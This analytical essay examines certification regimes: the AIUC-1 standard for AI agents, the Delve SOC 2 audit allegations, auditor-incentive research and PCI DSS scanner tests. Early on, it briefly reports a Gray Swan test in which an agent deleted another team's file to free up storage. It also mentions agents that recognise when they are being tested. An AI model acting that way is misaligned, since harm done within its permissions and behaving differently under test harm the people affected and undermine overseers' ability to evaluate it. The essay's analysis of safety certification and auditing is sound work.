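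This definition describes well what can go wrong when a chatbot talks to a customer, but apart from deception it has little to do with agents as such. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file to free up storage said nothing offensive, so it would easily have passed a test of this kind. AIUC-1 covers actions separately, under B006, D003 and D004, which address whether an agent exceeds its authority. But that agent presumably had permission to delete files, so it might have passed there too. Neither definition covers harm that an agent does within its permissions and without saying anything offensive.

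F002 covers catastrophic misuse, here meaning the use of an agent to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its only "should" item is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. A firm that builds an agent on a leading company's model can meet it with the developer's published safety report, without running its own tests. Monitoring the agent's users for signs of weapons work is a "may" item. F002 therefore implies that an agent is safe from catastrophic misuse if the developer of its model has tested the model for that risk.

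F002 accepts a developer's tests of its model as evidence, and there is a decent argument for this. A twenty-person startup should not be running bioweapons tests, and the developer has already paid specialists to do it. Repeating the tests for every customer-service agent would add cost and reveal very little. But the developer's report describes the model, and the startup may have given that model new tools and instructions or removed a filter. AIUC itself argued to the Financial Stability Board that tests of a model do not establish that a particular deployment has suitable controls, and it tells banks not to rely solely on the kind of evidence that F002 accepts.

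Some measures that many people would consider central to agent safety are optional. These include C007, which has a system flag risky outputs for human review, and C009, which gives users a way to pause, stop or redirect the agent. Human approval before a sensitive action is a supplementary control under D003. The closest requirement to a mandatory stop button is for failure plans under domain E, for which AIUC suggests "system freeze capabilities" as an example. Making all of these measures mandatory would be excessive for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours but a reasonable minimum for one that moves money, and both agents can carry the same certificate.

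### Quarterly revisions

AIUC publishes a new release every quarter and keeps a public log of the changes. The first-quarter release in January 2026 clarified existing requirements and introduced controls specific to voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). That quarter, AIUC also merged E007 (documenting the approval of system changes) into E004 (accountability for those changes), and E014 (transparency reports) into E017 (transparency policy). LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI frameworks, lists 49 items in the January version. AIUC keeps retired numbers in its list, so there were probably 51 before the mergers.

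By the July release the total was back to 51, so AIUC had added two requirements in the second or third quarter. One is almost certainly A008, on leaked passwords and other secrets, because Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter that reviewed the standard favourably, had counted only seven requirements in the data domain. The other is probably B010, on the security of code that an agent writes, because it has the last number in its domain and complements A008, which also covers secrets left in generated code. The fourth-quarter release was due on 15 October 2026, so the July counts may already be out of date.

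AIUC has added requirements, but up to July it had not dropped one outright. The two it retired survive inside other requirements. The January and July versions have the same six domains, and AIUC has so far put new risks into them whether or not they fit. A requirement about agents that recognise when they are being tested, for example, would have to go under safety, reliability or perhaps security. The July release has no such requirement.

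A year is too short to call this lock-in. The six domains are broad enough to cover many requirements, and reorganizing them every quarter would inconvenience users for little gain. A clearer sign of lock-in would be a requirement that stays after evidence shows it is useless. AIUC is in an unusually good position to collect such evidence, because it tests certified agents four times a year and will see insurance claims from some of them. It could compare test results with claims to find out which requirements predict trouble. If AIUC published even rough results, outsiders could assess the quality of its revisions as well as their number.

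The new material also seems to follow the market. Controls for voice agents arrived in January, around the time ElevenLabs became the first certified voice company, and the two requirements added by July concern agents that write code, one of the main commercial uses of agents. This may simply be good maintenance, since a standard should cover the agents that people are selling. But it also means that a risk not tied to a product category is less likely to be covered in the next release.

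On paper, this revision mechanism compares well with the alternatives. The cycle is short, the change log is public, and no certificate lasts more than a year. A firm certified the day before a release could stay certified under the old criteria through that release and perhaps three more, which is tolerable. The weak point is that AIUC controls the text. Contributors can advise the company, but nobody outside it can force a change.

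### Signs of entrenchment

The list of certificate holders is still short. The wiki ai-era lists the automation company UiPath, certified in March 2026, along with ElevenLabs and Intercom's customer-service agent Fin. CPA Practice Advisor (2026), a trade publication for accountants, adds Fieldguide, which makes agents for auditors, in May, and the finance-software company BlackLine in November. KPMG is the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. Several holders announced that they were the first in a category, such as voice, enterprise automation or "agentic financial operations platform". Adoption is still at such an early stage that buyers can hardly be locked in to the standard.

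The supporting trades are growing faster than one might expect from such a list. Besides Schellman and BSI, Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November, after a provisional one. Each of these firms now has services to sell around AIUC's numbered list and staff who know it. They resemble David's typists, but most of them also audit against other standards and would lose less if AIUC-1 fell out of use.

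The compliance software company Drata (2026) built AIUC-1 into its product by July, with ready-made requirements, controls and policy templates, so that customers "do not have to start from scratch". Credo AI has added the standard to its governance platform. For a small firm, these tools can turn weeks of work into days. They also make starting from somebody else's policy template the easiest way to get a certificate, and checkbox compliance tends to begin that way. Each new release of the standard now also means work for the software companies.

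Resilient Cyber reports that AIUC's published crosswalks map every AIUC-1 requirement to existing standards, and praises AIUC for adding to what companies already have instead of replacing it. Relying on older standards this way could make AIUC slower to address a risk that those standards don't cover.

According to AgentCertified, a site on agent certification, AIUC-1 is the first published standard to link audit outcomes to insurance premiums, and ElevenLabs became the first policyholder in February 2026. ElevenLabs contributed to the standard, earned the certificate and bought the policy within the standard's first year.

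The biggest step came on 19 October 2026 with a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that developed SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

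Until then a buyer had to know about AIUC-1 to ask for it. Many procurement forms already ask for SOC 2, and the accountants who write those reports already visit the firms that sell agents. If the pairing catches on, buyers could get AIUC-1 by requesting SOC 2 on the forms they already use. In terms of the switching example, this could bring a large share of buyers to the same certificate at once, and a rival with better criteria would then have to displace both SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The offering was less than two months old at the start of December, so it is too early to say whether buyers want it.

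The AICPA might also improve AIUC-1. AIUC has so far answered to nobody, and a professional body with a reputation to protect might insist on changes that a startup's customers would not. But the AICPA can do this only if it gets a say over the criteria, the tests or the choice of auditors. If it only lends its name, the bundle makes AIUC-1 harder to replace without making it better.

### Objections to the scheme

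In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser accepts the certificate as helpful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but raises three problems with how the scheme works.

The first is scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the firm decides what counts as one, which of its agents to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A company could certify a cautious agent that drafts replies, and put the logo on a page that also sells an agent with access to customers' bank accounts. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. The July requirements still contain no definition, although AIUC offered one to the Financial Stability Board that month. AIUC described an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, select, sequence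 and execute actions. Adding that definition to the standard would help, but only a clear statement of scope on the certificate can stop firms from choosing the agent that is easiest to certify.

Zeltser also objects that the firm seeking certification picks its own auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and one known for being quick and easy will attract customers who want that. This pressure has already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC's split of the work offers some protection, because an auditor can go easy on the paperwork but does not run the attacks on the agent. AIUC can also withdraw an accreditation, though it needs auditors to grow.

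The third objection is that this protection puts AIUC in charge of nearly everything else. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. According to Schellman's description of the process, AIUC's staff also help firms prepare. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where the companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it, a practice that helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

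### Whether insurance disciplines the certifier

AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes this as aligning incentives. It is a better reply than most certifiers could give. The rating agencies did not have to pay when the bonds they had rated failed, whereas an insurer that keeps certifying careless firms and covering their losses will go broke.

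The reply holds only if AIUC bears some of the losses and its share is large compared with what it earns by certifying. Suppose that certifying a careless firm earns AIUC *f* in a year and raises the chance of a claim by *q*. If the average claim is *L* and AIUC bears a share *r* of it, the expected cost to AIUC of certifying the firm is *r* × *q* × *L*. AIUC loses money on the firm only if this exceeds *f*.

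As an invented example, let *f* be $50,000, *q* be 2% and *L* be $5 million. If AIUC bears the whole loss, certifying costs it $100,000 on average, so it should refuse. If it has passed 90% of the risk to other insurers, certifying costs it $10,000 on average and earns it $50,000. AIUC breaks even when it keeps half the risk. If a firm takes the certificate without the insurance, *r* is zero regardless of AIUC's contract with other insurers, and only AIUC's reputation is at stake.

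The strength of the founders' reply depends on how AIUC divides its income between certification and insurance, and on how much of each claim it pays from its own funds. Zeltser's account of the reply gives neither figure. Young insurance companies commonly design and sell policies while established insurers carry most of the risk, and the podcast discusses Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share a risk. If AIUC works this way, the assertion that losses hit it directly is at best partly true. However, the insurers behind it would have a strong reason to check its work, and they might have more money and patience for this than any buyer. AIUC could answer much of the objection by publishing these figures.

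Even an insurer that keeps the whole risk can certify a riskier agent and charge a higher premium instead of refusing the certificate. This is sound business, since the premium covers the extra claims. But the buyer of the agent sees the certificate and not the premium, which is in a confidential policy. Two agents with very different chances of causing harm could therefore carry the same logo.

Insurance also covers only the losses written into the policy. Neely advises executives to ask who underwrites an agent and what the policy excludes, and repeats the company's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Under a policy capped at $5 million, AIUC would pay the same for a $5 million accident as for a $200 million one, and it would pay nothing for harm to people who never make a claim. Insurance should therefore make AIUC most careful about frequent, moderate, insurable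 losses, such as a wrong refund or a leaked customer file. It gives AIUC much less reason to be careful about catastrophic misuse, where F002 already requires the least.

The incentive is weakened further because certification income arrives within weeks, while claims may take years. AIUC has raised $40 million from investors and needs to show growth in the meantime. There is no publicly known case of AIUC certifying an agent it should have refused. The insurance argument is plausible, and it can be tested once there are claims to compare with certificates.

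### What AIUC told the Financial Stability Board

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board published draft practices for banks and other financial institutions that use AI, and invited comments. In its response of 22 July, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and recommended that the Board prescribe no particular certification framework, although asking the Board to name AIUC-1 could have helped lock in the standard. AIUC argued that institutions should be free to use an equivalent method, and accepted that those with sufficiently skilled and independent people could do the review themselves.

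AIUC is the company best placed to set the dominant standard, but it warned that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If one test misses a flaw, every agent certified with that test may share it, and every buyer will feel reassured at the same time. This is among the better arguments against letting a single standard win.

AIUC also told the Board not to confuse certification with assurance, which AIUC uses to mean examining whether the controls on a particular deployment are well designed and work. Neither guarantees safety, and the bank remains responsible for its own use of the agent. A bank that took this seriously would treat an AIUC-1 certificate as one piece of evidence among several.

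AIUC's response is stricter than AIUC-1 about changes to an agent. In the response, AIUC proposed that a bank should reconsider the affected tests and approvals when an agent gets a new model version, tool, system prompt or permission. AIUC-1 requires the firm to approve such changes and test them internally, but it requires outside tests only "at least every three months". It allows an earlier outside test after a change but does not require one. A firm that replaces its model the week after a retest can therefore use the new one for almost three months before AIUC runs adversarial tests on it.

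In its response, AIUC asked the Board to encourage qualified external assessment for agents with substantial autonomy, among other cases. Any such rule would enlarge the market in which AIUC is an early seller. AIUC attached the full text of AIUC-1 and an appendix that matches selected controls to each of the Board's 12 proposed practices. A bank looking for a quick way to show that it follows those practices could use the appendix, which already contains AIUC's numbering.

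## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. The AICPA is piloting its joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering and expects a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. SOC 2 is 15 years old, and many American software firms can't sell to large companies without a report. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a startup whose software helps firms obtain the reports, of supplying hundreds of them without real audits. Delve denies this.

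### What the auditor examines

A firm seeking a SOC 2 report describes its system and lists its controls. It then hires a certified public accountant (CPA), who compares those controls with the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must include security, and the firm chooses whether to add the others.

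Most of the criteria set a goal, such as restricting access to data or having the board oversee management, and leave the firm to decide how to meet it. Under each criterion, the AICPA also lists "points of focus", which are features a good control might have, but a firm does not have to address all of them. As Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains, the firm and its auditor determine whether the controls meet the criteria.

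This freedom makes sense because a cryptocurrency exchange and a payroll company face different risks. But two firms with equally clean reports can have very different security, and a buyer has to read the reports to find out.

For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period. This is usually six to 12 months, according to Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur and former compliance officer, in *Delve into compliance theatre*. He gives the example of recovering laptops from people who leave a firm. The firm tells the auditor that 117 people left during the period, and the auditor picks nine of them and asks when each laptop came back.

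If ten of the 117 laptops never came back, a random sample of nine would include at least one of them about 57% of the time. An honest auditor can therefore miss a real problem. But the firm doesn't know in advance which names the auditor will pick, so it has a reason to recover every laptop.

In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls and lists the tests behind it. The opinion can be clean or state where the controls fell short. Strictly speaking, no company becomes "SOC 2 compliant", but buyers and sellers still talk about compliance, and many treat the report as a pass.

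### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

A company that outsources its payroll depends on the payroll processor's figures, so the company's auditor needs to know whether those figures are reliable. A processor with 200 clients might have had to receive 200 auditors. In 1992, the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), under which one auditor examined the processor and wrote a report that all the clients' auditors could use. The processor chose the objectives its controls had to meet, which did little harm while the readers were accountants who knew what to look for.

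In the 2000s, data centres and hosting companies began advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although the standard concerned financial reporting and no such certificate existed. Each firm also set its own objectives, so it could choose easy ones. By 2010 the research company Gartner was publicly warning buyers that a SAS 70 report did not prove a supplier was secure. The AICPA replaced SAS 70 in 2011. It created SOC 1 for controls over financial reporting and SOC 2 for data security, with common criteria instead of each firm's own objectives.

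This was an improvement, though it took years of obvious misuse to bring it about. Much of the old practice survived. The firm still describes its own system, picks its own controls, and hires and pays the auditor. The two types of report also come from SAS 70. According to NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, the AICPA had written most of its rules on auditors' independence with audits of financial statements in mind. The AICPA's ethics committee adopted clarifications for other work, including SOC 2, only in December 2025.

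The AICPA has since revised the criteria at a moderate pace. It published a draft in September 2016 and included the result in its 2017 edition, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria*. In October 2022 it revised the points of focus, adding subjects such as hardware inventories and recovering equipment from remote staff who leave. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes these additions as new control requirements. But firms don't have to address every point of focus, so some could get a clean report without changing anything.

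### How demand spread

A firm that wants a clean SOC 2 report has to show that it manages the risks from its suppliers. The simplest way is to ask every supplier for a SOC 2 report, and those suppliers then ask their own. McKenzie calls this design "viral". Purchasing software later automated the request, so companies now receive it even from customers who may never have thought about whether they need the report. McKenzie's own firm recently received such a request.

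As a result, a startup may need a report to make its first sale to another company. If that sale is a $15,000 pilot, a thorough audit could cost more than the contract brings in. The startup wants the cheapest report its customer will accept, and the customer may only check that the report exists.

Dozens of software companies now sell tools for SOC 2 audits that connect to a firm's systems and collect evidence automatically, replacing folders of screenshots. Used well, these tools should make audits better as well as cheaper. For example, they can check the accounts of all 117 people who left a firm, when an auditor would have sampled nine. But most of these companies are not CPA firms and cannot sign the reports. Some have therefore built networks of accounting firms and refer customers to them, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes.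 An auditor in such a network has to please both the firm it is auditing and the software company that sends it business.

That article appeared in February 2026, about six weeks before the Delve story broke. In it, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained about template reports: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". The accountants it quotes compete with the cheaper firms, so they have an interest in saying this, but they had already publicly described much of what the anonymous customer would soon allege.

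### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after leaving MIT. They promised that AI agents would cut months of compliance work to days. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the company went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation, and claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026.

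In December 2025 an anonymous emailer told a few hundred of those customers that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. One recipient investigated with people at other customer firms. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published online under a pseudonym on 18 March 2026, presents the results.

The author describes buying from Delve, which first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report and dropped the price to $6,000 when the author's company threatened to go elsewhere. For that price, Delve also offered certification to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. McKenzie says that much testing alone normally costs in the mid-five figures in the United States, and finds it credible that nobody did the testing.

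According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform let customers publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any of the work. It also supplied pre-filled forms, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and accounts of simulated security incidents, and customers could accept each form with a click. The author's company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them, and the web page helped it close deals. If this account is true, the company was partly responsible as well as a victim.

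The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before customers had supplied their evidence, and that the audit firms then signed them. More than 99% of recent customers allegedly used two audit firms. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve presented its auditors as American when they were Indian "certification mills" with nominal US offices.

The leaked reports are the main evidence. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a software vendor's account of the case, gives the best-known figure from the analysis: 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, or 99.8%, used an identical template. According to Development Corporate, that share of the reports contained the same boilerplate text, including its grammatical errors. The figure doesn't mean that 99.8% of the words matched. Auditors normally reuse boilerplate, but the repeated errors suggest that nobody read the text closely. They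 don't show that nobody did any tests.

The 259 Type II reports in the leak are harder to explain. McKenzie says that none recorded a security incident, a personnel change or a lost customer during the period it covered. He estimates that the firms employed about 5,000 people. Even at an annual turnover of 8%, which is low for startups, about 100 of them should have left in three months.

At the same rate, a company of 20 people has a 67% chance of losing nobody in three months, so a buyer who received one report would have had no reason to doubt the claim. The chance that 259 such companies all lose nobody is about one in 10⁴⁵, but only somebody with many reports could have seen the pattern.

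### Delve's reply, and what is established

Delve replied on 20 March that the post was misleading. It attributed the similarities to standard controls and auditor-supplied templates, and said it did not prescribe the final reports. It also said that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, and were responsible for finalising their own documents.

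In a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik went further, describing the author as an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. How someone obtained a spreadsheet does not affect its accuracy, but it is a reason to ask what they left out.

Kaushik also apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows. These steps are not an admission of fraud, but Delve would probably not be rebuilding its network of auditors if it were satisfied with them.

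| Claim | Delve's position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet tracking customers' audits got out | Accepts this, and blames theft | Agreed |
| Reports shared much of their text | Calls the overlap normal | Agreed in part, with the extent and meaning in dispute |
| Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before seeing evidence | Says it does not prescribe final reports | Alleged |
| Customers received fabricated evidence | Says the documents were templates for customers to adapt | Alleged |
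| Auditors signed without testing | Describes them as independent and accredited | Alleged |

An internal audit at the dictation company Wispr Flow, a Delve customer, found gaps "between policy and implementation", Sherry reports. This supports the claim that reports could hide weak security, but does not show who was at fault. Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* reports that a journalist contacted all 11 customers named in the post, and that none of the handful who replied stood by the company. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Neither the customers' replies nor the removal shows that the allegations are true, since customers and investors have good reason to leave a company accused of fraud even if the accusations are false.

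Two of the most vocal sources warrant some caution. The author is anonymous, and several commentators have speculated about ties to a competitor. McKenzie, who finds the allegations credible, discloses that his podcast has carried advertisements for Vanta, a possible competitor of Delve. Most of the important claims could still be checked against records of real audits. Delve could settle much of the matter by showing the correspondence between auditors and customers, but its published replies include none.

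### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have made a public finding on the allegations. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but the site treats the allegations as proven and is a weak source on legal matters. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable, which could include Delve's customers.

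The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not name Delve, reports that the AICPA told reviewers in a May 2026 alert that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across about five engagements by different partners. If these are identical because the auditor did not respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review. In June, AICPA staff were due to start contacting reviewers early about firms that do SOC 2 work.

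This is a sensible response to template reports, and it came within two months of the post. Five small firms that all report no departures could still be telling the truth (the chance is about 13% at the rate above), but five identical sets of tests would be hard to excuse. Its weakness is that the inspected firm normally hires its own peer reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest one level up.

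Penalties may become harsher. *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would let a hearing panel terminate a firm that fails to improve, with notice to state boards. The proposal was due for a vote in May 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. The AICPA had begun discussing it with regulators before the Delve post, so it can't be a reaction to the case.

The AICPA is revising the criteria more slowly. In October 2026 it published draft changes to the Trust Services Criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects a shorter set of criteria that covers newer technology, including AI. In November the AICPA proposed changes to the criteria for how firms describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).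 In February it had proposed separate changes to the general standards for this kind of work, which would not take effect until June 2029 (Accounting Today, *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*).

### What happens when somebody else pays the auditor

A randomised trial in India gives much stronger evidence on auditors' incentives than the single, disputed case of Delve. The state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change that arrangement for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

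In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some of the same auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure particulates accurately.

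Emissions in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, or about a fifth of the typical spread between them, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Both groups faced the same emissions limits, so the state reduced pollution by making violations harder to hide, without changing the criteria.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve without repeat measurements or bonuses for accuracy. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than an auditor's judgement about whether a control is adequate. For SOC 2, the nearest equivalent would be a second accountant repeating a sample of the tests. This should work for checking whether laptops were recovered, but less well for assessing the board's oversight of management.

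Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) shows the effect on buyers by comparing websites that held the TRUSTe privacy seal with a large set of others. Edelman judged the sites using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones. The gap persisted among complex commercial sites, which are more likely to want a seal.

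A shopper who knew nothing else about a site would therefore have done better to treat the seal as a warning. This is adverse selection, and doesn't mean that the seal made any site worse. The owner of a rival seal, BBBOnline, checked applicants more strictly, and sites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. This suggests the problem was lax certification rather than seals themselves.

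In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. Better privacy criteria would not have affected sites that went unreviewed.

### What better criteria could fix

Some of SOC 2's weaknesses come from its criteria. They set goals and let each firm choose its controls, so a buyer cannot infer from a clean opinion that, for example, all laptops are encrypted. The AICPA could require every firm to have a few specific controls. It could also ask for evidence taken directly from a firm's systems where possible, since a log of closed accounts is harder to fake than meeting minutes. And it could set a minimum period for Type II reports that is long enough to rule out three-month examinations like those Delve offered. Each change would raise costs for small firms, and a fixed list of controls would become outdated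 sooner than the present goals.

The pressure to audit quickly and cheaply comes from the market. The audited firm wants a report, the software company wants a satisfied customer, and the auditor wants the next referral. The buyer needs the audit to be thorough but does not pay for it and rarely reads the report. The results from Gujarat suggest that changing who appoints and pays the auditor can do far more than rewriting the criteria, provided somebody also checks the auditor's work. Large buyers could do some of this by paying for repeat tests at a few suppliers each year.

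The AICPA already requires auditors to be independent and to gather evidence before giving an opinion, so if Delve did write auditors' conclusions before anyone had seen the evidence, it was not exploiting a gap in the rules. A dishonest platform could falsify the paperwork for an extra criterion too. Detecting and deterring fraud takes comparisons between reports, protection for whistleblowers, and a real risk of losing a licence.

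Ordinary templates, hurried auditors or fabrication could each explain the 493 matching reports, and each would need a different remedy. A standards body may wrongly treat every audit failure as a problem with how the criteria are written, because rewriting them is the easiest remedy to announce.

AIUC could adopt Gujarat's audit reforms fairly cheaply, since it already accredits its auditors and deals with every applicant. It could collect the audit fee itself, assign auditors at random instead of letting applicants choose, and have a second firm repeat some of the checks. However, AIUC earns money from certification, whereas Gujarat's regulator earned nothing when a factory passed, so the second firm would have to report to someone other than AIUC.

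## The payment card industry's security standard

Any shop that accepts Visa or Mastercard has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), although no US federal law requires it. The card companies wrote the standard and made it compulsory through contracts. AIUC-1 could become compulsory in the same way if a few large buyers of agents insisted on it. PCI DSS dates from 2004, and researchers have since tested the firms that check compliance and the wording of the standard, and found serious problems with both.

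### How a private standard became compulsory

The card brands originally had separate security rules, and a retailer that took several brands of card had to satisfy each brand's rules. Visa led the effort to merge them, and version 1.0 of PCI DSS appeared in December 2004. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. The Council's director, Robert Russo, described retailers' frustration with the old arrangement at a hearing in March 2009 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

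The standard groups its criteria under 12 requirements, ranging from firewalls and antivirus software to access limits, logging and a written security policy. Its central rule forbids businesses to keep the secret data from a card's magnetic stripe. A breach revealed in June 2005 showed the danger of keeping such data. Thieves had taken the details of 40 million cards from the processor CardSystems, which had kept unencrypted data that its contracts required it to delete.

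The Council publishes the standard but cannot punish anyone. The brands require compliance from the banks that handle card payments for merchants, and the banks require it from the merchants. A brand can levy fines or stop a merchant from taking its cards. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft-supplies chain Michaels, testified that a retailer like his could not survive without taking Visa. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites an assessor who put the fines at $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixes the problem. Visa also offered large US merchants $20 million in incentives, and by the time of the hearing about 90% of them had shown that they complied.

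Larger merchants are checked more closely. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit by a Council-approved assessor. A merchant with fewer than one million only has to fill in a questionnaire about itself and pass a quarterly remote scan of its website, which for most merchants is the only outside check. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions on the longest questionnaire, and that lying on the form appeared to carry no direct legal penalty.

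### Who controls the text

By 2009 more than 500 organisations were taking part in the Council's consultations. A board of 21 advisers, two-thirds of them elected, included Wal-Mart, Microsoft and British Airways. Still, Jones told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the card companies and banks kept all the power over the standard and the fines. As a retailer he had an interest in saying so, but he gave two examples that are hard to dismiss.

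Jones's first example was encryption. PCI DSS made an exception for card numbers travelling over a private network, and the banks would not accept encrypted numbers. Michaels therefore had to decrypt its customers' card numbers before sending them for approval. It had been asking for three years to send them encrypted, and one reply was that Michaels could pay the banks' costs. His other example was the storage of card numbers, which Michaels kept mainly because banks demanded them when a customer disputed a charge. Jones said the brands could have removed this need by giving every transaction its own approval number.

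In both cases the standard specified how merchants should guard card numbers, while the card companies did not change the parts of their own system that put the numbers at risk. This is a fairly mild form of standards capture, since the companies did want less fraud, but it directed effort away from making stolen numbers less useful. Britain had begun moving to chip cards, and losses on transactions there fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to figures read out at the hearing. Thieves responded by using counterfeit British cards in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe, including the United States.

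Retailers' objections continued in May 2016, when the National Retail Federation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the PCI Security Standards Council on antitrust grounds, Fortune (2016) reported. The federation said the Council met none of the government's principles for voluntary standards bodies. The Council had told the federation in an earlier letter that participating organisations get two chances to comment before each revision. Retailers can therefore comment, but the card brands still make the decision.

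### A shop built to fail

Rahaman and colleagues tested the remote scans by building a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. Under the Council's guidelines, a merchant must fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies as an ordinary customer would. Four of the companies had the Council's approval, and the other two sold PCI scans without it. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the scanning company required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

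| Price per year | Council-approved | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None reported that the shop sent customers' login details unencrypted, and none found that an attacker could get into the database by typing commands into a login form, a well-known attack called SQL injection. SQL injection flaws are hard to detect from outside, and the scanners' traffic suggests they tried. Passing the shop despite a flaw they had found is harder to excuse. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. By the researchers' count, at least five of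 the six broke the guidelines.

A merchant could not have judged quality by price, either. The $2,995 and $495 services gave identical results because they ran on the same scanning system. Six scanners are too few to judge an industry that had 97 approved companies in April 2019. But the merchant chooses and pays its scanner, so the incentive problem is the same as with SOC 2.

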